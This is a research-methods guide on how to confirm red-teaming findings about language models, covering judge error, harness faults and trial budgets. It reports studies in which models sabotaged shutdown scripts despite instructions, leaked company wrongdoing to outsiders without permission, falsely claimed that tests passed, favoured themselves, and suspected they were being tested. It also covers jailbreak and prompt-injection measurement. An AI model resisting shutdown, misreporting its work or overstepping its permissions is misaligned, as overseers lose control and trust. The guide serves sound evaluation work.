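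A consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time. OpenAI's models looked less misaligned with GPT-5 as the judge than with other judges, so it is sensible to use a judge from a different developer than the target model's. Petri's judges also sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, contrary to the written criteria, when it contained something else worth attention. Adding separate categories such as "disappointing behavior" seemed to reduce this, and making the judge quote its evidence before summarizing reduced invented details.

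A model may be the wrong judge for the false test report. Gupta and colleagues warn that model judges may be unreliable on questions with an objective answer, such as whether code works or an agent completed its task. A short script can search the log for the test command to check whether the agent ran the tests. The judge then only has to decide whether the agent's final message claimed that the tests had passed.

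### Ten harmful verdicts in a row

Repeating the judge's verdict uses no requests to the target model. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, studied a strict version of this, in which a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safety training) counts as successful only if the judge rates the response harmful k times in a row. They tested four published attack methods on five open-weight models, using two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges.

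Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 configurations. With the judge at temperature 0, the rate didn't fall. Under the ten-verdict rule, one attack succeeded on only 32% of prompts at a judge temperature of 1.0, compared with 86% at temperature 0, so the randomness came from the judge. A judge behind a paid API may vary even at temperature 0. Monteuuis and colleagues also sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting and got exact-match rates of 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

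The experiment doesn't support the paper's conclusion that a single verdict inflates the success rate by 12 to 24 points. An all-of-k rule measures consistency, and its pass rate falls as k grows whenever verdicts vary, whether or not the single verdict was biased. Suppose 100 responses are all truly harmful and the judge independently flags each one with a probability of 95% per call. A single verdict then gives a success rate of 95%, while the ten-verdict rule gives 0.95^10, or 60%, much further from the true rate of 100%. If the responses were mostly borderline or harmless, the same fall could bring the measured rate closer to the true one. Only independent labels, such as those from a careful human reading, could distinguish these cases. The flat result at temperature 0 likewise shows only that the judge repeated its answer.

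The prompt set was also small. The main text describes ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the success rate for a single pass through them by ten points. The appendix, however, computes its confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. At a 50% success rate, the interval is about ±1.4 points for those 5,000 runs, but about ±13 points for the 50 runs that ten prompts would give. The five runs of each prompt are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

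All-of-k rules are even stricter when applied to fresh responses from the target model. The appendix gives the chance of k successes in a row as p^k, so a false test report that occurs in 20% of responses would pass a five-in-a-row rule only 0.03% of the time. Such a rule makes sense for testing how dependable an attack is, but an investigator who used it to decide whether a finding is real would throw out most real findings.

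A majority vote is a better use of repeated verdicts on one transcript. With the judge from the earlier example, taking the majority of three verdicts would cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.7% and raise the sensitivity from 90% to 97%. Requiring all three verdicts to be positive would nearly eliminate false positives but lower the sensitivity to 73%. These figures assume that errors are independent across calls. If the judge misreads a transcript the same way each time, voting won't correct the error.

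### Faults in the harness

Sometimes the judge reads the transcript correctly, but the transcript is misleading. For example, the bug-fixing agent might try to run the tests but make a formatting error in the tool call. The harness discards the call and returns an empty result. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, so the agent reports that the tests passed. The judge finds no test run in the log and flags the agent's report as false.

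While testing Petri, Anthropic found that GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, which it reached through OpenRouter, often failed to use the required format for tool calls, which made their audits hard to interpret. The model running the audit can also fail. In that role, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target model in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. The investigator can catch these faults by saving the raw requests and replies, not just the cleaned-up transcript, and counting the calls that the harness rejected.

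A reply cut off after the first paragraph can also falsely look like a success, because a model may start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. Beyer and colleagues favour judging the whole reply, up to the point where the model ends its turn. Most APIs report whether a reply ended naturally or hit the length limit, and the harness should record this for every trial. It should also check whether the judge's input was truncated, because truncating a long agent session may remove the lines that show the tests running.

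Reasonable set-ups can give different rates. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with small changes to the formatting around the conversation, the filter on permitted tokens and the model's numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and was 47% without a system message. An investigator who rebuilds a scenario and gets a lower rate may be seeing the effect of a similar difference in set-up.

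Simulated users can also lead the target model into the behaviour. In early whistleblowing tests, Anthropic wanted to see whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, but the auditor sometimes asked, "Are there any authorities that should know?" A model that then suggested contacting the authorities was answering that question. In the bug-fixing scenario, a simulated user who writes "so the tests all pass now, right?" invites the false report. The investigator should read the user's side of the transcript first, and then use the same neutral version of it in all the confirmation runs.

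In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) used software to search for cases in which an agent built on GPT-4o-mini followed malicious instructions planted in the files it read. One run produced 26 findings, of which five (19.2%) passed verification. A finding passed only if the log showed a planted instruction followed immediately by a dangerous operation that succeeded. Across their experiments, Bhatt and colleagues put the share of false positives at 70% to 90%.

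The 19.2% comes from a single run on one older model, and its 95% interval is 9% to 38%. In another experiment, repeated with five random seeds, one configuration produced anywhere from 0 to 16 findings, so one run is a poor guide to the next. More generally, a search that earns points for flags can end up collecting the detector's mistakes. One version of the search earned bonus points for setting off the detectors and for signs of a real attack, and none of its 18 findings passed verification.

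Their verification rule also has a gap, because a dangerous operation that follows a planted instruction may have another cause. For example, an agent told to tidy a folder might have deleted the file anyway. To find out, the investigator needs to run the same task without the planted instruction as a control.

### Whistleblowing on harmless conduct

Anthropic used control conditions in a case study released with Petri. The auditor had target models act as autonomous agents in fictional organisations and gave them routine work, such as summarising documents for a meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing was buried in the files, and in some runs the models disclosed it to outsiders without permission. After reading transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, the researchers picked four factors that might explain the disclosures and varied each one in new runs on several models. They counted only transcripts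 that the judge scored 9 or 10.

Models reported wrongdoing much more often when they acted independently than when they assisted a human user. When they had a user, they usually told the user. They also preferred internal channels when the organisation's leaders appeared uninvolved. Dramatic lines such as "The FDA cannot find out about this" had a measurable effect only on Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1.

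For the fourth factor, Anthropic removed the wrongdoing. In one scenario, the company dumped clean water into the ocean, which the documents explicitly described as safe. In another, it put sugar in candy. Models still sometimes tried to report the company, though less often, so wrongdoing raises the reporting rate but isn't necessary for reporting. Without this control, an investigator might have concluded that the models were responding to serious harm.

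Anthropic takes this as support for the idea that the models were partly playing a role in a story that seemed to call for a whistleblower. There is another possible reading. The clean-water documents still contained messages about keeping the matter "under wraps", and a cover-up is a reason for suspicion even when a document says the water is safe. The control removed the harm but kept the secrecy. To separate the two, an investigator could vary both, as in these hypothetical results:

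| | Messages urge secrecy | No secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic waste | 12 of 40 reported | 10 of 40 reported |
| Clean water | 6 of 40 reported | 0 of 40 reported |

Here secrecy alone would account for the reports about clean water (an exact test comparing 6 of 40 with 0 of 40 gives a p-value of 1.3%). If the model reported clean water without any secrecy, the story explanation would fit better. The full design takes 160 trials, but an investigator on a small budget could run just the bottom row, which bears most directly on the question.

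### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The best-known recent argument about a control condition concerns Palisade Research's shutdown experiments, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). Palisade is a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Each model worked through simple maths problems on a computer and, partway through, received a notice that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, for instance by editing the script that would shut the computer down.

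Schlatter and colleagues then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Critics objected that the models had two conflicting orders, because a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish the problems. In response, the researchers tried four clearer wordings, the last saying that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the sabotage but didn't end it. Codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

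Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested the same objection at about the same time in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They rebuilt the scenario from Palisade's published transcripts and ran it mostly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the third problem, the model was told that requesting the next one would shut the machine down. They counted the model as compliant only if it made that request immediately.

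| Condition (1,000 runs each) | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
| --- | --- |
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction says that shutdown takes precedence | 100% |
| Same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original wording, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The last row is the control condition, which keeps the shutdown but removes its conflict with the task. The resistance disappears in that condition. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time there and with the clearer instructions, over 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour in this scenario better than a survival drive. They don't rule out a mild preference for survival, but they consider the scenario too confounded to measure one.

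These percentages aren't directly comparable to Palisade's. DeepMind counted any action other than the immediate request as non-compliance, including listing the files or trying to save work, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. This difference probably explains most of why Gemini complied with the instruction to allow shutdown in all of Palisade's runs but only 84% of DeepMind's. DeepMind's researchers also made two changes at once when they clarified the instruction. They specified which order took priority, and they told the model to keep requesting problems because they had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the remaining 16% may therefore have been attempts to comply.

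The exact wording is at least part of why Palisade's clear prompts failed where DeepMind's succeeded. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's prompts in their own version of the scenario, those prompts were also less effective than the ones they had written. A reader's comment on the Palisade report also suggests that wording matters. The reader rewrote the prompt to describe the task as a scoring scheme in which the model earned points for allowing the shutdown, and clarified confusing details about how to submit answers. Shutdown avoidance fell to 0 of 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini and 1 of 100 for codex-mini. The reader had tuned the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the o3 result is the more independent test.

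A wording that removes a behaviour is easier to interpret when the researcher didn't search for it. Someone who keeps rewriting a prompt until the sabotage stops has selected for that outcome, just as a red-teamer selects prompts that cause it. Palisade has since made a similar argument, and added that it found the sabotage in about the second set-up it tried.

The two sides now disagree less than the headlines suggested. Palisade also attributes the behaviour largely to a drive to complete tasks and says it never claimed a general survival drive. It wrote in a December 2025 fundraising post, *Help keep AI under human control*, that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. In February 2026, Palisade reported a robot version of the test in which explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate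 it in simulated trials.

Researchers and commenters still disagree about how much the behaviour matters. DeepMind's researchers see a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, and little evidence of a model with its own agenda. One commenter on their post replied that avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt the current task is exactly the reasoning that worries people, since being switched off interferes with almost any task. Both positions fit the control result. The observation that some models sabotaged a shutdown script, even after direct instructions not to, has held up well. An investigator who had written up the finding as "the model wants to survive" would have had to withdraw it, because that claim has not held up.

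### Signs that the model knew it was being tested

A model that suspects a test may show more or less of the behaviour being tested than one that doesn't. Schlatter and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which models showed more self-preservation when they stated that the situation was real. In the DeepMind experiment, suspicion often accompanied resistance. Gemini's written reasoning often suggested that the real puzzle was to complete the maths problems while getting around the shutdown notice.

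Rajamanoharan and Nanda had a model judge, with some human checking, look for the puzzle idea in the non-compliant runs. It appeared in 33% of them with no advance instruction and in 89% when the prompt told Gemini to allow the shutdown. That is about 310 and 140 runs per 1,000, so the instruction removed nearly all of the resistance that didn't involve the puzzle idea, but only about half of the resistance that did. This suggests that the idea sustained some of the resistance. But the figures cover only non-compliant runs. If the idea was just as common in compliant runs, it wouldn't explain why Gemini resisted.

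Simulated scenarios contain many clues that they are tests. Anthropic found Petri messages dated 2024 in tests of models trained on later data. Petri's simulated users asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as real people and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Among the 16 models in Bloom's benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues found repeated remarks about being in a test in the outputs of Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.

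One response is to discard the transcripts in which the model writes that it suspects a test. Gupta and colleagues removed such transcripts, along with unrealistic and invalid runs, from a set of 150 runs that tested whether Sonnet 4.5 favours itself when judging, and the measured rate rose slightly. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the remaining runs may differ from the discarded ones in other ways, such as topic or length. Reporting the rate both with and without those transcripts is safer.

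Changing the scenario gives stronger evidence. For the false test report, the investigator could replace the simulated files with a real project and a test suite that runs, and interleave these trials with the original version. If the agent misreports the tests at a similar rate in both, the artificial details probably didn't cause the behaviour. If it stops in the realistic version, the finding may apply only to scenarios that look like evaluations. But a real test suite also changes what the agent sees, so the investigator would need to restore the old details one at a time to learn which mattered.

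## Should confirmation runs repeat one prompt or vary it?

An investigator with 60 trials left could send the original prompt 60 times, send 60 reworded versions once each, or do something in between. Repeating the prompt shows whether it reliably produces the behaviour, and varying it shows whether other wordings produce the behaviour too.

### What each pattern of results means

Suppose the investigator runs the original bug-fixing prompt ten times and 20 variants once each. The counts below are hypothetical.

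| False reports on the original | False reports on the variants | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 of 10 | 17 of 20 | The behaviour is common across this type of situation |
| 9 of 10 | 7 of 20 | The behaviour extends to other wordings, but less reliably |
| 9 of 10 | 0 of 20 | The behaviour is real but depends on something the variants changed |
| 0 of 10 | 5 of 20 | The situation produces the behaviour, though the original prompt may not be a good example |
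| 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | The behaviour is rare, or the first sighting was an artefact |

In the third row, nine hits in ten runs put the original prompt's rate between 60% and 98%, and 20 misses put the average rate across variants below about 14%. The investigator can restore the original details a few at a time to find the one that matters. But the misses don't show that no other wording triggers the false report. If one wording in ten triggered it every time, there would still be a 12% chance that 20 randomly chosen variants all missed.

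The second row has two possible explanations. Every variant might trigger the false report about 35% of the time, or seven wordings might always trigger it while the other 13 never do. Rerunning the seven successful variants once each would usually show which explanation is right. Two or three of them would repeat the behaviour under the first explanation, and all seven would under the second.

The fourth row is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five hits would fall among the variants 11% of the time even if the original and the variants all had the same hit rate.

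A badly written variant can produce what looks like a real change in behaviour. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried five wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One left out the request to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Messing excluded that wording, because scoring its cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance in the average score due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

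Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, guarded against this by having a model write the rewordings, deleting near-copies, and using other models to check that the rest kept the original meaning. People who reviewed 1,072 pairs agreed with those checks 97% to 98% of the time. A red-teamer's variants often change more than the wording, such as the programming language, so the investigator should list beforehand what every variant must keep. For the false test report, that might be a slow test command and a request to run it. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom's automatic generation can't guarantee that only one word changes between two cases. A comparison that precise needs fixed prompts.

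### Dividing 60 trials between variants and repeats

If the investigator wants the average rate across a type of situation, two kinds of variation make the estimate uncertain. The between-variant variance, σ_b², measures how much the true occurrence rates differ from one variant to another. The within-variant variance, σ_w², measures how much results differ when the investigator repeats the same variant. For yes-or-no results, it is the average of p(1 − p). With M randomly chosen variants and R independent repeats of each,

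variance of the average = σ_b²/M + σ_w²/(MR).

Suppose a behaviour has an average rate of 20%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between variants. The between-variant variance is then 0.04 and the within-variant variance is 0.12. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the average.

| Design | Variance of the average | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 variants, 1 run each | 0.04/60 + 0.12/60 = 0.0027 | 5 points |
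| 12 variants, 5 runs each | 0.04/12 + 0.12/60 = 0.0053 | 7 points |
| 1 variant, 60 runs | 0.04/1 + 0.12/60 = 0.042 | 20 points |

All three designs use 60 trials, so the second term is the same in every row. The first term differs because the designs use different numbers of variants. Even a million repeats of one prompt would leave a standard error of 20 points, because that prompt might be unusual. The effective sample sizes of the three designs are 60, 30 and about 4 independent trials.

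The tester chose the original prompt because it worked, so it is probably unusual. The average across variants should therefore exclude it, just as the estimate of p excludes the discovery trial.

Running each variant only once gives the most precise average, but it can't separate variance between variants from variance between runs of the same variant. Twelve hits in 60 could come from 12 variants that always produce the false report or from 60 that each produce it 20% of the time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by model judges, uses three repeats for this reason.

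With only a few repeats per variant, the variants will also appear to differ more than they really do. Suppose 12 variants run five times each give 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 false reports. The observed rates range from 0% to 60%, with a variance of 0.0364. Averaging p̂(1 − p̂)/(R − 1) over the variants, where p̂ is a variant's observed rate and R is the number of repeats, gives an estimate of 0.0317 for the variance due to chance. That leaves an estimated 0.0047 for real differences between variants, so these counts are weak evidence that wording matters at all.

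Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, demonstrated this inflation by giving a judge identical inputs under different prompt labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per condition, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041. A correction similar to the one above brought it to −0.005.

### When new variants have a set-up cost

The formula favours one run per variant as long as new variants are free. In practice, a new variant may need its own project files and a few test runs to check that the harness works. Let s be this set-up cost, measured in trials. M variants with R repeats each then cost M(s + R), so a budget of B trials pays for M = B/(s + R) variants. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

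variance = (σ_b² + σ_w²/R)(s + R)/B = (σ_b²s + σ_w² + σ_b²R + σ_w²s/R)/B.

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on R. One grows with R and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

σ_b²R = σ_w²s/R, so R = √(s × σ_w²/σ_b²).

With the variances from the example, and if setting up each variant uses as much of the budget as 12 trials, the best R is √(12 × 3), or 6. A budget of 180 trials then covers ten variants with six runs each, which gives a standard error of 7.7 points. Thirteen variants run once each would give 11.1 points, and four variants run 30 times each would give 10.5. R doesn't need to be exact, because halving or doubling the best value increases the standard error by only about 5%. If s is zero, the formula gives R = 0, which in practice means one run per variant.

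The best R also depends on what the investigator measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling explained 11%. For fluency, the figures were 4% and 34%. If setting up each prompt takes the equivalent of ten trials, the formula gives about two repeats per prompt for originality and nine for fluency.

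If the aim is instead to confirm one prompt, every trial should go to repeating it. The investigator wants that prompt's own rate, p, so differences between variants add no error, and the set-up is already done. The variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/R, so if p is 20%, 60 repeats give a standard error of 5 points. Running 60 variants once each would measure the average across variants equally well but would not directly estimate the original prompt's rate.

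An investigator who wants both answers can start with repeats and switch to variants once the original is confirmed. Wald's test with p0 = 2% and p1 = 20% takes about 12 trials on average when the true rate is 20%. That leaves 48 of the 60 trials for variants, which gives their average a standard error of 5.8 points, compared with 5.2 if all 60 were variants.

### How much does wording change the results?

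Faghih and colleagues compared repeats and rewordings. Four models answered about 400 questions on facts, common misconceptions and school mathematics, with seven wordings of each question and five samples per wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. The exception was a model that got about 1% of the questions right.

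With Qwen-3 8B on the questions about misconceptions, results disagreed 17.2% of the time between different wordings and 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same. The probability that two yes-or-no results disagree is twice their variance, so the within-wording variance was about 0.033 and the between-wording variance about 0.053. With variances like these, repeating one wording would quickly stop improving an estimate of the average across wordings.

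Faghih and colleagues also found that using five different wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1 to 10 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five were correct by up to 11 points. An extreme example shows why. If half the wordings always work and half never do, five attempts with one randomly chosen wording will either all succeed or all fail, with a 50% chance of each. Five attempts with different randomly chosen wordings have a 97% chance of at least one success, but only a 3% chance of five. For the same reason, a best-of-k rate from repeats of one prompt can understate the risk from an attacker who also changes the wording.

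These questions had correct answers, so the effect may differ in size for misbehaviour. *SyPS* (2026), a test of how phrasing affects flattery and agreement with users, applies a similar check to behaviour. It compares three kinds of social cue, such as asking for reassurance, using two paraphrases of each, and checks whether the effect keeps the same direction. Two paraphrases can expose an effect that depends on one phrase, but they are too few to estimate the variance between variants well.

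Lowering the temperature can make repeats of one prompt agree more while making wording matter more. Suppose running the tests leads by one logit on half the prompt variants, and skipping them leads by one logit on the other half. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the leading option, so repeats of any single prompt look consistent, although the average rate of skipping across variants is still 50%.

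Feng, Meng and colleagues had a Qwen model judge pairs of answers under 48 wordings of its instructions. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, their measure of variation between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while their corrected measure of variation between wordings rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected measure stayed at 0.055, so it did not show the increase. The model was acting as a judge, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that chooses between two actions. An investigator who confirms a finding at temperature 0 should therefore use most of the remaining trials on variants of the prompt.

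### Bloom's variance experiments

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to run each of 50 scenarios five times, then compared the spread of the judge's scores, on a ten-point scale, with their average. Scores varied little for scenarios with high or low averages and most for those with middling averages. In a second Bloom experiment, they generated ten base scenarios with five variants of each and found the same pattern within the groups of variants.

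They conclude that small differences in the interaction can push a middling scenario's score up or down. The scale explains part of the pattern, since a scenario can average close to 10 only if nearly every score is close to 10. But it doesn't require middling averages to come from varied scores, since a scenario that averages 5 could have scored 5 every time. The result therefore shows that middling averages often came from a mixture of higher and lower scores. An investigator who sees one middling score shouldn't assume that the next run will score similarly.

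The experiments don't show whether wording or repetition matters more. Each group of five variants had one run per variant, so the spread within a group includes ordinary run-to-run variation. Even the repeats weren't exact, because Bloom's simulated user adapts to the target model's replies.

The pattern suggests giving more repeats to scenarios with middling hit rates. To estimate the average rate over a fixed set of scenarios, the best number of repeats for each is proportional to its standard deviation, so a scenario with a rate of 50% should get about 2.3 times as many as one with a rate of 5%. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses the same principle to divide judge calls among responses. But the investigator has to estimate the standard deviations first. A scenario with no hits in five runs has an estimated standard deviation of zero and would get no more trials, although its true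 rate could be as high as 45%. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make this kind of allocation less efficient than an equal split, so an equal split is safer with pilots of five runs.

### Rebuilding a test of self-preference

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a test of self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when it should be neutral. Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the test in Bloom and ran it on four Claude models, with three suites of 50 runs per model. For example, a model might have to choose the best of several similar texts after being told that it wrote one of them. The Bloom results ranked the models in the same order as the system card, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. The main text of their report calls the ranking only "similar".

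The absolute values differed because the system card gives the percentage change in how often a model picks an option when that option is linked to its identity, while Bloom gives the share of runs in which the model favours itself. A model that would have picked its own text half the time anyway could score high on Bloom's measure and zero on the system card's. The rebuilt test therefore supports the ranking but can't confirm the original rates.

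The new test also wasn't fully independent, because Bloom received four example transcripts that mirrored the original one. Without examples, its scenarios took a different form and the measured bias was lower.

Gupta and colleagues then changed the settings and used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, to measure how well the rankings agreed. W was 0.66 for changes in the number of examples, 0.63 for conversation length and 0.38 for how much the evaluator model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three models changed. The claim about Sonnet 4.5 is therefore much better supported than the full ranking.

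In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested the cultural values of 20 models. The models' ranking stayed much the same across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. If an investigator rebuilds a scenario with new code and a new judge, comparisons between models should hold up better than exact rates.

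### Studies that divide a fixed number of calls

Messing extends the two-level formula to questions, wordings, judges and repeats. Adding questions or wordings reduces the variance that each contributes. Extra repeats reduce only the noise between repeated calls, which is already divided by the number of questions, wordings and judges. After a small pilot, the investigator can put the estimated variances into the formula and compare designs before running them.

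Messing tested this on 200 MMLU questions by simulating three designs that used the same number of calls. The first ran each question three times in a single wording. The second ran each question once in a single wording, so it covered more questions. The third followed the pilot's estimates, adding new questions until they ran out and then new wordings. The first design had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the third. The second stopped improving once it had used every question, and at large budgets it had about twice the error of the third.

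A test on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, varied the wording of the judges' instructions while keeping the target models' responses fixed. Judges were the largest source of variance at 44%, and the wording of their instructions contributed less than 0.5%. Because the responses were fixed, the result doesn't show how target models react to reworded prompts. Using three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while better designs at the original cost cut it by only 9%.

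Intervals based only on reruns can also make differences between models look more certain than they are. In Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work at a command line, the published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Intervals that also allowed for differences between tasks and harnesses separated none of them.

In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) argue for some repetition. If every repeat of a coding task gives the same result, one run per task gives the exact benchmark score, but an evaluator who runs each task only once can't tell whether repeats agree. They had five recorded results for each of 880 tasks and compared two ways to sample 1,100 of the 4,400 results. One drew a result for every task and a second result for 220 randomly chosen tasks. The other drew 1,100 results at random from the whole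 set. The first gave narrower 95% intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

The advantage depends on repeated runs of a prompt usually giving the same result. The main version of the method gave wider intervals in 138 of 144 conditions on records of agents that made up to two attempts at a task. Cheng and colleagues also warn against treating their savings as safety guarantees. They estimate the average of a fixed set of recorded results, whereas a red-teamer usually wants to know how likely the behaviour is in future runs.

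Researchers disagree about how much repeats help. Didenko and colleagues cite a model by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. That coefficient measures how reliably a set of scores compares its subjects. They also cite *Stochastic CHAOS*, which favours repeated sampling because a single deterministic run can hide unlikely behaviours. This concern is closer to red teaming, where the behaviour of interest may be rare.

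Adding scenarios doesn't guarantee a reliable safety comparison either. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a reliability of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, for comparing models across four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model). It projected 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds. With only five models, the 95% interval for the 0.25 estimate ran from 0 to 0.88, so the projection is very uncertain.

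The gains that Messing and Cheng and colleagues report are for benchmark averages. They apply best to similar questions, such as how often an agent misreports tests across many coding tasks, where new tasks are usually more useful than repeats. To learn whether one transcript reflects a repeatable behaviour, the investigator has to rerun the prompt that produced it.

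## What do rate limits and prices allow?

An investigator plans a confirmation run as a number of trials, but providers limit requests and tokens and charge by the token. To work out how long 300 trials will take and what they will cost, the investigator has to convert them into requests and tokens.

### Limits on requests, tokens and spending

Rate limits cap the number of requests a program can make per minute and the amount of text in them, measured in tokens. Once the program reaches either limit, the API returns an error instead of a reply. Anthropic sets separate limits for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Some services also cap requests or tokens per day.

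These limits can apply over less than a minute. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that capacity refills continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may work as one request a second, and a burst of 30 can fail even if the program sends nothing else that minute. A sudden rise in traffic can also trigger errors while the customer is still under every published limit. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Starting with 300 trials at once therefore risks failed requests.

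Each provider sorts its customers into tiers, with higher limits for those who have spent more or have a longer history. The table gives published limits from September 2026 for OpenAI, 2 October for Google and 1 December for Anthropic.

| Service | Lowest standard paid tier | Highest standard tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute; $100 a month | 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute; $200,000 a month |
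| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,000 requests, 2 million input and 400,000 output tokens a minute; $500 a month | 13,000 requests, 10 million input and 2 million output tokens a minute; $200,000 a month |
| Google, Gemini API | $10 per ten minutes; $250 a month | $200 per ten minutes; $20,000 to over $100,000 a month |

The per-minute figures for Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists different tier names and a lowest limit of a million tokens a minute for Astra, so the limits in the investigator's own account settings are a safer guide. Google shows each model's request and token limits only inside a customer's account. Google's spending limit covers a rolling ten-minute window and doesn't apply to every account. Where it applies, a $60 job on the lowest paid tier takes at least 50 minutes, however many tokens the other limits allow.

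OpenAI moves customers to higher tiers automatically as they pay more, starting at $5 for Tier 1 and reaching Tier 5 at $1,000. Google also requires 30 days between the first payment and its top tier. Anthropic does not move customers up for deposits or purchases, but a customer using at least half of their current limits can ask for higher ones. New Anthropic customers may start below the lowest limits in the table. An investigator who expects a large run should therefore check the account's tier weeks in advance.

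Limits also change quickly. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, reported that OpenAI raised the lowest tier's limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. A job of 12 million tokens would have taken almost seven hours under the old limit and 24 minutes under the new one.

### How long will 300 trials take?

The minimum running time in minutes is

the larger of (requests ÷ requests per minute) and (tokens ÷ tokens per minute).

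Suppose the investigator wants 300 trials of the bug-fixing scenario. Each trial makes ten requests and uses 40,000 tokens, so the job needs 3,000 requests and 12 million tokens. With limits of 500 requests and 200,000 tokens a minute, the job would take 6 minutes under the request limit but takes 60 under the token limit, so raising the request limit wouldn't make it faster.

Finishing in an hour also requires running trials in parallel. If each trial takes four minutes, running them one after another takes 20 hours. To complete five a minute, the harness has to run about 20 at once.

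Limits usually apply to a whole organisation, so a colleague's experiments draw on the same allowance. If the judge is the same model as the target, its tokens count too. When input and output tokens have separate limits, the investigator divides the number of tokens needed by the limit for each and uses the longer time as the estimate.

### What will they cost?

The cost is

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + judge input × judge input price + judge output × judge output price.

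Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on the models below, so the total cost depends on the split between them. In this example, each trial has 38,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, so all 300 trials use 11.4 million input tokens and 0.6 million output tokens. The prices come from OpenAI on 27 September 2026 and Anthropic's *Pricing* on 25 November 2026.

| Target model | Input and output price per million tokens | Cost of 300 trials |
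| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $144.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $115.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $57.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | $28.80 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $1.44 |

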